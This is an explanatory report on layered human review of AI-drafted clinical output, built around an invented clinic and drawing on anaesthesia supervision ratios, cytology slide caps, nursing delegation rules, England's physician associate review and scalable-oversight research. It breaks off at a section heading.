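# Layered human oversight when the reviewer of AI output lacks full expertise

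## What is layered oversight, and why might the reviewer know less than the AI?

In layered human oversight, people with different levels of expertise and authority check an AI system's work. The least specialised person usually reviews it first, and the expert reviews it last or not at all. In an invented clinic, used as the example throughout this report, an AI drafts 400 medication changes a day. A nurse reviews them all, approves most, corrects a few and refers any that look doubtful to a physician. The physician sees only the referred changes but is responsible for all 400.

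Each level in such a chain is a tier, with its own reviewer, information and authority. The nurse is the first-line reviewer, who checks the AI's output first and may know less about the subject than the task requires. The physician is the accountable supervisor, the expert who answers for the decision whether or not they examined the case. Both work within an institution that bought the AI and set the nurse's workload.

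| Tier | What it has to go on | What it can decide | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The electronic record, as far as staff have filled it in | Which change to draft, and with what justification | Nothing, except by drafting no change |
| Nurse | The draft, the record and sometimes the patient | Whether to approve, correct or pass up | One change, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Physician | The cases the nurse passes up | The treatment in those cases | One change at a time |
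| Institution | Totals, complaints and incident reports | Who reviews, how much, and what must go up | The AI as a whole |

The weak point is in the physician's row. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model and tested no reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to the clinic. If the nurse approves a dangerous draft without recognising the danger, the physician never reviews it.

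How much the AI may do alone is separate from how many people oversee it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels, from supplying information (A0) to managing care autonomously and adaptively (A4). The clinic belongs at A2, "human-confirmed execution", where the AI prepares an order ready to carry out and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the order is released. At A3, the AI may act within set bounds without case-by-case authorisation. If the clinic's nurse stops reading the drafts, the clinic is arguably operating at A3, even though it is still nominally at A2 and nobody decided to change the level.

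### Layers with different jobs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI for a specific task. Overseers monitor and intervene, and they succeed if harm becomes less frequent and less severe. Layered oversight therefore involves much more than passing output through a series of finer and finer checks. "Deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to glance at the screen, since an organisation has to assign overseers and train them.

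The framework has at least three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting or halting individual outputs. Systemic oversight means monitoring many cases over time and changing the AI, the workflow or the staff's training. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts.

The worked example is an AI that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets the scans, compares the AI's finding with the image, decides that a wrong output endangers this patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer monitors dashboards of false alarms and missed findings, and considers whether patients are getting too much or too little treatment. A radiology governance committee can limit the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and notify the vendor. The committee exists to address faults that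 do not show in any single case, such as a bias against one group of patients, so its members don't need to read scans better than the radiologist does.

In these terms, the clinic's nurse and physician both work in the real-time layer. If the clinic hired a second physician, more people would examine drafts, but none of them would be checking whether the AI errs more often for patients with kidney disease, which is the institution's job.

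Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The trials tested whether the template was usable and helped people think, but did not measure errors caught. The framework is therefore best used to describe the oversight roles, since the trials don't show that filling them works.

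### The clinical chain

Human versions of this chain have existed in medicine for decades. The attending physician, called a consultant in Britain, is at the top of the chain and is a fully trained doctor with final responsibility for the patient. A resident is a qualified doctor still training in a specialty, and a British registrar is a resident in the later years of that training. A nurse practitioner is a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe, in some places independently. A physician assistant, or physician associate, has shorter medical training than a doctor and usually works under a physician's supervision. A nurse anaesthetist is a nurse with advanced training who gives anaesthetics, often while a physician covers several operating rooms.

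*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) reports that physicians commonly give nurse practitioners and physician assistants considerable autonomy while remaining accountable themselves, but that there is no standard protocol for supervising them. Practice varies by country, role and personal preference.

The team, mostly from Google, built an AI version of the arrangement. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient but gives no individual advice. It then writes a case note and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician later reads these alongside the full transcript, makes any needed edits, and either releases the message or arranges a follow-up. Unlike in the invented clinic, the physician sees every case.

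### Knowledge, information and time

Suppose the clinic's AI drafts an order for diltiazem, a blood pressure drug, for a patient who already takes bisoprolol, a beta-blocker. Together, the two drugs can slow the heart dangerously. The nurse might approve the draft for any of three reasons.

The nurse may miss the interaction for lack of knowledge, information about the case, or time. If the nurse does not know about the interaction, training or a better-qualified reviewer would help. But the nurse may know about it and still miss it because a hospital cardiologist prescribed the bisoprolol and the clinic's record does not list it. More knowledge of pharmacology would not help then. Or the drug may be on the list, but two screens down, and the nurse is on the three-hundredth draft of the day. A nurse who reviews 400 drafts in eight hours without a break has 72 seconds for each.

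The distinction matters because organisations tend to treat oversight as a matter of credentials. The physician has more knowledge than the nurse but may have less information, having never met the patient, and no more time. Gaube and colleagues use signal detection theory to make a similar division. The relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. They say people can miss a cue because they have too little time with it.

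A reviewer who has all three can still lack authority. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* counts oversight as meaningful only if the clinician has the time and authority to reject the output, understands how the system fails, and can carry on safely without it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to provide control but lack these conditions.

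Automation bias and rubber-stamping are different failures of review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. Rubber-stamping is approving output without checking it in a way that could have led to rejection.

### The reversed gap

The clinic described so far resembles a hospital ward with software in place of the most junior doctor, except that a first-line reviewer of AI may know less than the system whose work they are checking. An attending usually knows more than the resident, and clinical supervision is designed around that difference. The attending can recognise the resident's mistake because they would not have made it themselves.

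There is fairly strong evidence that AI can outperform physicians on written and simulated cases, but it is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary practice. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) graded plans for primary care cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, Opus, scored 86.6 for initial treatment and 90.3 for the choice of diagnostic tests, while physicians scored 61.2 and 66.9. The weakest model, Gemini, scored only 62.9 on treatment, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which system a clinic has bought. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better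 at Diagnosing* (2026) noted that this result came from controlled simulations.

The g-AMIE study is the most directly relevant to review chains because it put the AI in the same position as the human juniors who usually fill it. In 60 text-based scenarios with patient actors, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants or a group of physicians with under five years of independent practice. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates the clinicians. The results also suggest that job title is a poor guide to who can judge what. On many measures the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians, perhaps because they had practised longer and were more used to this kind of intake.

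The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options. This is in tension with the treatment scores above, though the two may be measuring different things. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model can list every textbook test and precautionary referral in one answer without penalty, whereas a physician has to ration them across visits. A grader working from a written case may reward a long list that the patient, who has to attend all the appointments, may not value.

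A reviewer also doesn't need to know as much as the AI to catch its mistakes. The expertise gap that matters is between what the reviewer knows and what judging this output requires, and it can be small even when the AI's general knowledge is far greater. A nurse who sees a recorded penicillin allergy can reject a penicillin order without knowing which antibiotic would be right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) bases a method on the observation that narrowly specialised experts often cannot answer a hard question outside their field, but can reliably say that certain options are wrong. Physicians have the same limits outside their specialty, so passing a case up from a nurse to a physician does not guarantee that it reaches someone who knows more than the AI.

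AI researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. The paper adopts an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts come in only at the end to grade the result. In one example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice.

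The invented clinic has the same structure as long as the physician knows more than the AI. When the physician doesn't, the structure lacks an expert who can check the AI from a position of greater knowledge. The research has not yet turned into working practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production, and it reports no known literature on scaling human review to large volumes of AI output. Clinical supervision does offer a long record of one expert answering for many people's work, though the supervisor usually knows more than the people supervised.

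### Why organisations use such reviewers anyway

A reviewer might know less than the AI partly because the law requires a person to sign off whether or not they know more than the software. Rules in many countries require a licensed professional to remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that these facilities must designate qualified people to supervise each high-risk system.

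Experts are also scarce. MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* cites a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* describes how Akido, a Californian healthcare company, uses AI to help its physicians cover more patients. A medical assistant or community health worker meets a homeless patient while the company's AI prompts the questions, then produces a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of its reasons. A licensed provider must approve every recommendation, but one provider can oversee a team of assistants. The company says this lets its street teams handle thousands of patients.

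Scarcity is a less convincing reason for making nurses check AI output. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, deny that there is a nursing shortage. They describe nurses searching for errors in AI-generated orders and chart summaries, often with no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

Cost is another reason the reviewer may know less than the AI. An hour of a nurse's time is cheaper than an hour of a physician's, and the saving is often why the organisation bought the AI. When a narrow tool produces a score, the human only has to ask whether it makes sense in context. A general-purpose system produces the whole analysis, fluent and apparently well reasoned. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that this creates a contradiction, because checking such an analysis properly takes the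 time and expertise that adoption was supposed to free up. The clinic's 400 drafts are therefore cheap only while the review stays quick.

The best reason to keep the nurse is that the nurse may know things the AI does not, such as that the patient cannot afford the new drug or has quietly stopped taking the old one. This knowledge does not make up for gaps in the nurse's pharmacology, but it can catch errors that pharmacology alone would miss. Reviewers also bring a sense of timing and proportion. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, one physician refused the AI's suggestion to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test. The study had only nine physicians, all in primary care, and they relied on the AI most where they were least equipped to check it. They left their first plan unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases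 but only 7.5% of specialist ones. Most of their changes were improvements, and agreement with practice recommendations on the specialist cases doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%.

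## How many cases can one supervisor safely cover?

The clinic's physician answers for 400 drafts a day because the AI produces that many. Nobody first worked out how many a physician could answer for. The supervision ratio is the number of workers, cases or AI outputs that one supervisor covers at a time. US regulators have set numerical limits on this ratio, or on something close to it, for two kinds of medical work. They limit how many anaesthesia patients a physician may cover at once and how many cervical screening slides one person may read in a day.

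### Four operating rooms

When an anaesthesiologist, a physician who specialises in anaesthesia, covers several rooms staffed by nurse anaesthetists or residents, Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, calls it medical direction. It pays for this only if the physician directs no more than four cases at a time and does seven things for every patient. The eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, lists them. The physician must:

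1. examine and evaluate the patient beforehand;
2. prescribe the anaesthesia plan;
3. take part personally in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking them) where these apply;
4. make sure that a qualified person carries out whatever the physician does not;
5. monitor the anaesthetic at frequent intervals;
6. stay physically present and available for emergencies;
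7. provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

These duties constrain the physician more than the number four does. A general anaesthetic has one induction and one emergence, so four rooms with one operation each require the physician to be in a particular place eight times. The surgeons' timetable largely determines whether those times coincide.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains how to count cases in a revision to its claims manual, *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017). Every overlapping case counts towards the limit of four, including patients whom Medicare does not insure. While directing, the physician may handle a short emergency nearby, give an epidural for labour pain or check patients in the recovery room. A physician who leaves the operating area for longer, or spends a long time on one emergency, loses the fee for directing.

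The fee for each directed case is half of what the physician would earn by giving the anaesthetic alone. A physician who directs four similar cases at once therefore earns twice as much as for one case done personally. Above four, the payment drops to a small fixed amount per case. This billing threshold does not show that directing four cases at once is safe.

### When two patients need the same doctor

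A supervision lapse is a moment when a case needs a supervisor and none is free. Epstein and Dexter, in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (2012), estimated how often lapses would happen at different supervision ratios. They took all 15,656 anaesthesia records from a year of ordinary weekdays in 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia teaching hospital, and marked the critical portions of each case, the minutes when an anaesthesiologist ought to be in the room.

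Most critical portions were procedures. Induction ran from the patient's arrival in the room until three minutes after the breathing tube went in, and emergence covered the tube's removal and the next three minutes. Epstein and Dexter also counted nerve and spinal blocks, placing lines into blood vessels, turning a patient over, and the first two minutes of surgery under a block, in case the block had failed. They added signs of danger, such as oxygen saturation below 90% for two minutes or a median systolic blood pressure below 70 over ten minutes. These signs made up only about 15% of the critical time, and an anaesthesiologist could have predicted most of the rest from the day's schedule.

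The two researchers then compared the number of simultaneous critical portions with the number of anaesthesiologists available at each ratio. With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, 24 rooms have twelve anaesthesiologists, so a lapse occurs when at least thirteen rooms need one at the same time for five minutes or more. This would have happened on 35% of days. With one for every three rooms, there are eight anaesthesiologists, and at least one lapse would have occurred on 99% of days.

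These lapses were modelled from records of when patients needed an anaesthesiologist. The staffing was hypothetical, and the study did not measure harm. A lapse would usually make a patient wait. If two patients are ready for induction together and no colleague can step in, the second waits an average of 22 minutes. A lapse is dangerous when two patients deteriorate at the same time, which is much rarer.

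The percentages also depend on what counts as needing the supervisor. Epstein and Dexter deliberately kept their list short. A blood pressure of 220/140 for twenty minutes during a one-hour operation did not qualify, although it would almost certainly prompt a call. They also assumed that any anaesthesiologist could take over in any room, which makes the ratios look safer than they are. On the other hand, several of their colleagues thought that an experienced nurse anaesthetist could induce anaesthesia in a straightforward patient with the physician merely close by. If those colleagues are right, many of the 35% of days had no real lapse.

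Timing mattered about as much as the ratio. On at least 96% of days, critical portions peaked at or before 8 a.m. because the hospital started its first operations together. When Epstein and Dexter left out that early rush, as if the hospital had staggered its starts or brought in extra anaesthesiologists for the first hour, lapses at one to three fell from 99% of days to 14%. That is better than one to two with everyone starting at once. But the 14% figure doesn't account for lunch breaks, when somebody has to relieve the nurse anaesthetists. With breaks in the model, lapses at one to three rose to 62% of days, while at one to two they stayed at 2%.

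### The arithmetic of collisions

Collisions, when two or more cases need the supervisor at once, become more likely as the number of cases grows. Suppose each case needs the supervisor 10% of the time, independently of the others. With *n* cases, the chance that none needs the supervisor at a given moment is 0.9^*n*, and the chance that exactly one does is *n* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*n*−1). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of a collision. For four cases, this is 1 − 0.656 − 0.292, or 5.2%.

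| Cases covered | Chance that two or more need the supervisor at once | Equivalent in an eight-hour day | Chance that a case in need has a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5 minutes | 10% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 25 minutes | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 61% |

The last column, the one a patient would care about, gives the chance that when one case needs the supervisor, at least one other case does too. With ten cases, the average demand also equals all of the supervisor's time, so any backlog would be slow to clear.

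Sharing cases between supervisors reduces lapses. If two physicians each cover four cases and never help each other, somebody is left waiting about 10% of the time. If they share all eight cases, a lapse occurs only when three cases need a physician at once, and the figure drops to 3.8%. The French simulation by Paoletti and Marty, which Epstein and Dexter set out to test, also supported sharing. With one supervisor for every two cases, the risk of a lapse ranged from 14% to 87%. It was lower in larger suites and higher where operations were short, and adding one unassigned "floater" reduced it greatly.

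The assumption most likely to fail is that cases need the supervisor independently of one another. If 24 rooms each needed an anaesthesiologist 10% of the time at random, the chance of thirteen needing one at a given moment would be less than one in ten million. If each needed one 20% of the time, the chance would still be only about one in 4,600. Yet the Philadelphia records contained such a moment on a third of days, because the rooms kept the same timetable.

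In an AI review chain, doubtful cases can arrive all at once. If the clinic's software drafts its changes overnight, the whole day's doubtful cases are waiting at 9 a.m. Because the same software writes all the drafts, one wrong dosing rule in an update would produce a faulty draft for every patient on that drug, and the physician would get calls about all of them the same morning. The table therefore shows a best case for the clinic.

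### Do patients do worse?

Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, looked directly for harm among 578,815 adults who had major inpatient surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each operation, they calculated the time-weighted average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering. For example, if the anaesthesiologist covered two operations for 12 minutes of a two-hour operation, three for 60 minutes and four for 48 minutes, the average was 3.3.

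They sorted the patients into four groups by this score and counted those who died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication. The rate was 5.06% where the anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations, 5.25% for more than two and up to three, and 5.75% for more than three and up to four. After adjustment, the odds were 15% higher in the busiest group than in the one-to-two group (95% confidence interval 9% to 21%).

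Those headline comparisons omit the fourth group, 48,555 patients whose anaesthesiologist covered a single operation. The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* gives the overall rate as 5.19%. Working backwards from that gives roughly 4.8% for one-to-one coverage, which would fit the trend. This calculation may mix adjusted and unadjusted rates, so it is weak evidence that one-to-one coverage is safer than one-to-two. Burns and colleagues also excluded operations without a nurse anaesthetist or resident in the room, so even the one-to-one group had one professional supervising another and doesn't show what happens when a physician works alone.

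Anaesthesiologists who discussed the paper on the Student Doctor Network forum objected that the differences were tiny and reached statistical significance only because the sample was huge. They also disliked the combined outcome, which counts a death and a urinary complication equally. The second objection is stronger, since a rise in the total need not mean a rise in deaths. The difference between 5.06% and 5.75% is small for any one patient, but it matters to whoever sets the ratio because it means one extra patient harmed in every 145, or 690 in a hospital system that does 100,000 such operations.

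Confounding is harder to dismiss. The researchers matched patients on age, general health, type and length of operation, hospital and several other factors, but hospitals do not assign staffing ratios at random. One forum member said that their practice has each anaesthesiologist cover more rooms when the cases are easier. If that is common and the matching did not fully correct for it, the study understates the harm. But days when one anaesthesiologist has four rooms may also be days when the hospital is short of recovery nurses. The data cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of such a wider shortage, so the study could also overstate the harm.

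A smaller study found no such pattern. *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* (Lynch, Mongan and Hoefnagel, 2024) compared 15,084 operations in one Florida health system, in which an anaesthesiologist either worked alone or supervised two or three rooms. Complications and 30-day deaths did not differ in any clinically significant way. However, the anaesthesiologists working alone handled fewer than a tenth of the cases and had healthier patients. The analysis also combined the two-room and three-room cases with nurse anaesthetists, so it provides little evidence about the effect of going from two rooms to three.

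An average can also hide the patients for whom the ratio matters. The Harvard Gazette reported on a related practice, surgeons running overlapping operations. Among more than 60,000 operations, overlap did not raise the overall risk of complications or death, but high-risk patients and those having coronary bypass surgery did worse. Sachin Kheterpal, one of Burns's co-authors, told the University of Michigan that anaesthesiologists can cover four rooms but should do so only when they judge it safe. Adjusting the ratio to the case is probably safer than using a single ratio for every case, though harder to administer.

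### More supervision, not clearly fewer errors

If stretching supervisors does harm, bringing them closer ought to help. Finn and colleagues (2018) tested this in a randomised crossover trial on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. Twenty-two attending physicians each worked in two ways, in random order. In one, they joined the residents' morning rounds on patients already admitted. In the other, they were available but stayed away. (How much independence residents should have at each stage of training is a matter of delegation, which the next section covers.)

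Across 1,259 patients, the residents' teams made 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under closer supervision. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). Ciarkowski, summarising the trial for *The Hospitalist*, concluded that an attending's presence on rounds does not improve patient safety.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The error rate was 15% lower with the attending present, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the two arms as independent, gives a range for the true effect from a 35% reduction to an 11% increase. By the same calculation, a trial this precise would have had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about a third, and would probably have missed a smaller one. The trial gives good reason to doubt that joining rounds greatly improves safety, but doing so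 may still help a little. As Ciarkowski notes, the trial also took place at a single centre whose programme emphasises residents' autonomy.

Its findings on behaviour were clearer. Interns, who are residents in their first year, spoke for 55 minutes when the attending joined the round and 64 minutes when the attending was absent. With the attending present, 72% of interns and 58% of more senior residents felt autonomous, compared with 91% and 97% without. The rounds spent the same time discussing established patients either way, so the attending's talk partly replaced the juniors'. Every attending rated the quality of care highly when present, but only 80% did when absent. Supervisors may be poor judges of whether their own participation improved the work.

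In another experiment, described in *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure*, a Los Angeles hospital split ward teams with five trainees per attending into teams with two or three. Trainees and attendings preferred the smaller teams and reported more time for teaching and for patients. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ, but the smaller teams had only 184 patients, so only a very large difference in deaths would have been detectable.

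These ward studies fit the anaesthesia results better than they first seem to, because the two kinds of supervision differ. An anaesthesiologist must be present at specific moments, and a lapse means missing one of them. The attending who joins rounds supervises generally, with no particular decision to check. The evidence gives little reason to expect many fewer bad drafts if the clinic's physician spent an extra hour a day sitting beside the nurse. Spending that hour on the drafts most likely to hurt someone might do more, but neither study tested that.

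### A cap on reading

Anaesthesia ratios limit simultaneous demands on a supervisor. The clinic's nurse struggles instead with the amount of reading, for which the closest clinical precedent is Pap smear screening. A cytotechnologist examines each slide of cervical cells, passes anything abnormal to a more senior reader and reports most of the rest as negative. A slide wrongly called negative may get no further review, like a dangerous draft that the nurse approves.

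CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* traces the US slide cap to a *Wall Street Journal* story of November 1987 about "Pap mills", laboratories that pushed smears through at high volume. The following year, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which brought in the cap.

The current rule in the eCFR prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or from examining 100 in less than eight hours. Slides examined at different laboratories all count toward the same person's limit. The 100 is an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Within that maximum, each laboratory's technical supervisor sets a personal limit for every screener based on the screener's past accuracy, and reviews it at least every six months.

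The same rule also covers slides that screeners don't refer for further review. Before the laboratory reports results, a qualified second person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, including random cases and some from women at higher risk. If a patient is later found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. The laboratory also compares each screener's results with its overall results.

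None of this proves that 100 is the right number. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), a New York State standards document, has a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides. In *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012), Gill, a cytology consultant, told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but changing the numbers alone would not be enough. Gill wanted laboratories to define quality and measure what contributed to it.

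Regulators have already had to adapt the cap to machines. Roberson (2012) pointed out to the same committee that the 100-slide rule dated from before automated screening. With newer equipment, a screener can look only at selected fields of view instead of the whole slide. According to CAP Today, a slide cleared from those fields now counts as half a slide. If anything looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide, which then counts as one and a half. Flagging an abnormality therefore uses up more of the day's allowance, which creates a pull towards approval. An AI review chain that measured its nurses by drafts cleared per hour would create the same pull, without a cap to limit it.

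### From ratios to the 400 drafts

The nurse has 72 seconds per draft, while a cytotechnologist at the legal maximum has 4.8 minutes per slide, or 2.4 minutes if every slide counts as half. Reading the clinic's drafts would take 32 hours and four nurses at the slower pace, or 16 hours and two nurses at the faster one. These figures don't set a standard for the clinic, because medication changes differ from slides and many are trivial. But the clinic expects its nurse to read at least twice as fast as the law allows a specialist to read with a machine's help.

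The number four transfers even less well. The University of Michigan notes that an anaesthesia clinician is present throughout every operation that requires anaesthesia, so someone trained is watching the patient and can act while the supervisor is next door. No one watches a draft once the nurse has approved it. An anaesthesiologist also usually knows from the schedule or a monitor where to go, whereas the clinic's physician depends on the nurse for that information.

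Overload is also harder to notice with AI drafts than in anesthesia. When two inductions coincide, one patient waits and everyone in the operating suite knows it. A nurse with too many drafts can clear the queue by reading faster, and the clinic would have no record of a lapse even though hundreds of drafts might have had no real review. A limit on reading volume therefore suits AI output better than a limit on simultaneous cases, at least where drafts can wait an hour.

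The clinic could still adopt several parts of the anaesthesia rule. It could name the drafts that the physician must see in person, such as any new blood thinner, so that the physician's involvement does not depend entirely on the nurse's suspicion. It could count all the physician's other duties against the time available for review, just as Medicare counts patients it does not insure. It could release drafts through the day instead of all at nine, and keep a second physician on call for the busy hour.

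The financial pressure to give each supervisor more cases will be stronger with AI than in an operating suite. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion* (Hanmer, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) calculates when a British hospital saves money by replacing two physicians in two rooms with one physician supervising two anaesthesia associates, who have shorter training than doctors. It saves money only if each associate earns no more than about half the supervisor's salary, and advertised salaries were well above that. Covering more rooms also means hiring more associates, which reduces the saving. An AI system can produce another hundred drafts without another salary, so the obvious way to save more is to give each reviewer more to read.

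Adopting the cytology safeguard would use up some of the time saved. If the nurse approved 360 of the 400 drafts, someone qualified would have to re-read 36 of them before the orders went out. At 4.8 minutes each, that is nearly three hours a day. If the physician did it, those hours would be added to the time spent on the 40 drafts that the nurse corrected or escalated.

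## What can be delegated, and on what conditions?

A physician with enough time to supervise still has to decide what to delegate. Delegation means giving a task to someone less qualified while keeping responsibility for that decision. The clinic's physician delegates whenever the nurse approves a draft alone. Nurses, physicians and pharmacists have each written down when delegating is reasonable, and some of their conditions are much stricter than the clinic's.

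### The five rights

American nurses use a checklist called the five rights of delegation when they hand a task to a less qualified nurse or an assistant. The current version is in the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), a joint statement by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing.

| Right | What it requires | What it might mean in the clinic |
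|---|---|---|
| Task | The employer's written policy covers the task and sets its limits | A list of the medication changes the nurse may approve |
| Circumstance | The patient is stable, and the nurse reassesses if that changes | No solo approvals for a patient just out of hospital |
| Person | The assistant has the skills and knowledge for this task | The nurse has passed a test on drafts with known errors |
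| Directions and communication | The assistant gets specific instructions, understands them and accepts | The nurse knows which test results to look for and whom to tell |
| Supervision and evaluation | The delegating nurse monitors, stays available and follows up | The physician takes calls and later looks at how approved cases turned out |

The guidelines also bar a nurse from delegating clinical reasoning, nursing judgment or critical decisions, however capable the assistant is. An assistant may take a blood pressure, but the nurse decides what the reading means. The assistant may not change the task without asking or pass it on to someone else. An assistant who lacks training, or who performs the task too rarely to do it safely, must decline it.

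Under the guidelines, the employer tests each assistant's competence in each delegated task, keeps the results on file and repeats the test periodically. A general qualification is not enough, because delegation in this sense covers only work beyond a person's usual role. Checking AI-drafted prescriptions is arguably beyond a nurse's usual role, so a clinic that followed the guidelines would train and test its nurse on that work before the nurse started doing it.

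These rules are expert consensus. NCSBN convened two panels in early 2015 to review the literature and research it had funded. Their work shows what experienced nurses consider safe, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors.

The nursing guidelines do not cover a physician who delegates to a nurse, but they help show what the clinic could delegate. Deciding whether a new drug suits this patient takes judgment, so under the guidelines the clinic could hand over only the parts of the review that need little judgment, such as confirming that the dose matches the protocol, that the recorded allergies do not conflict with the drug, and that the kidney test is recent.

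### Supervision that loosens with experience

Physicians delegate judgment to doctors they are training. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programmes, sets out three levels of supervision in its *Common Program Requirements*. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is with the resident for the key parts of the patient encounter or, in some circumstances, follows it live by video. Under indirect supervision, the physician is not watching but is immediately available to advise and can step in. Under "oversight", the loosest level, the physician reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

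First-year residents start under direct supervision. They gain independence as supervisors come to trust them with particular kinds of work, so one resident may work under different levels of supervision on the same day. Programmes must also define which situations require a resident to contact the supervisor, however confident the resident feels.

US states have set blunter rules for physician assistants. Some cap the number that one physician may supervise, and some require the physician to co-sign a share of the assistant's charts. Texas's Senate Bill 406 (2013) let one physician delegate prescribing to as many as seven physician assistants and advanced practice nurses, rather than four. California's Senate Bill 697 (2019) kept a cap of four but dropped the state's co-signature rules, leaving such details to each practice's written agreement. North Dakota went further that year and stopped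 requiring a written agreement with a physician in most settings.

A cap limits the supervisor's load, much like Medicare's limit of four anaesthesia cases. A co-signature records that a physician signed, but not whether the physician read the chart. Neither controls which patients the assistant sees, which became the main dispute in England.

### England's physician associates

The National Health Service (NHS) expanded its use of physician associates and anaesthesia associates before settling what they could safely do. Doctors and coroners raised concerns, some after patients had died. In November 2024 the health secretary commissioned the *Independent review of the physician associate and anaesthesia associate roles* (Leng, 2025), which considered whether the roles were safe and effective and what they contributed to clinical teams.

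Gillian Leng took evidence from patients, staff groups, employers, professional bodies and academics. The research on safety was limited and did not establish whether associates did worse than doctors in comparable work. Leng found no convincing case for either abolishing the roles or leaving them unchanged. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, argued in *The Leng Review exposes “catastrophic failures in NHS leadership”* (2025) that the review proved NHS England had introduced the roles and encouraged their growth without robust evidence of safety.

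The review's 18 recommendations would change the supervision and the task. Associates would become "physician assistants", to make clear that they are not doctors. A named doctor would take overall responsibility for each one. Assistants would see undifferentiated patients, those with no diagnosis yet, only in defined circumstances. According to the UK government's *Patient safety boost as PA review recommendations accepted*, ministers accepted all 18 recommendations on the day of publication and promised to train doctors in line management so that they could supervise properly.

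The BMA welcomed the new title but wanted a single national list of what assistants may do, arguing that each employer would otherwise still decide locally. It also saw a contradiction between the limit on undiagnosed patients and the review's plan to let assistants be the first contact for minor and common conditions in general practice. In the BMA's words, "Minor complaints are only minor in retrospect". A doctors' union has an interest in how much work goes to non-doctors, but the objection is a good one, because giving easy cases to the less expert person works only if someone can tell beforehand which cases are easy.

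The associates' union, United Medical Associate Professionals, opposed the new restrictions as a threat to its members' jobs. In its *Response to the recommendations of the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025), NHS England acknowledged "short-term uncertainty" for the staff affected and asked employers to keep supporting them. When that letter was updated in mid-August 2025, a month after ministers accepted the recommendations, NHS England had published guidance for employers but still had to develop the detailed implementation plan and the national clinical protocols. The protocols matter most here because they would define which undiagnosed patients an assistant may see.

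### Technicians who check technicians

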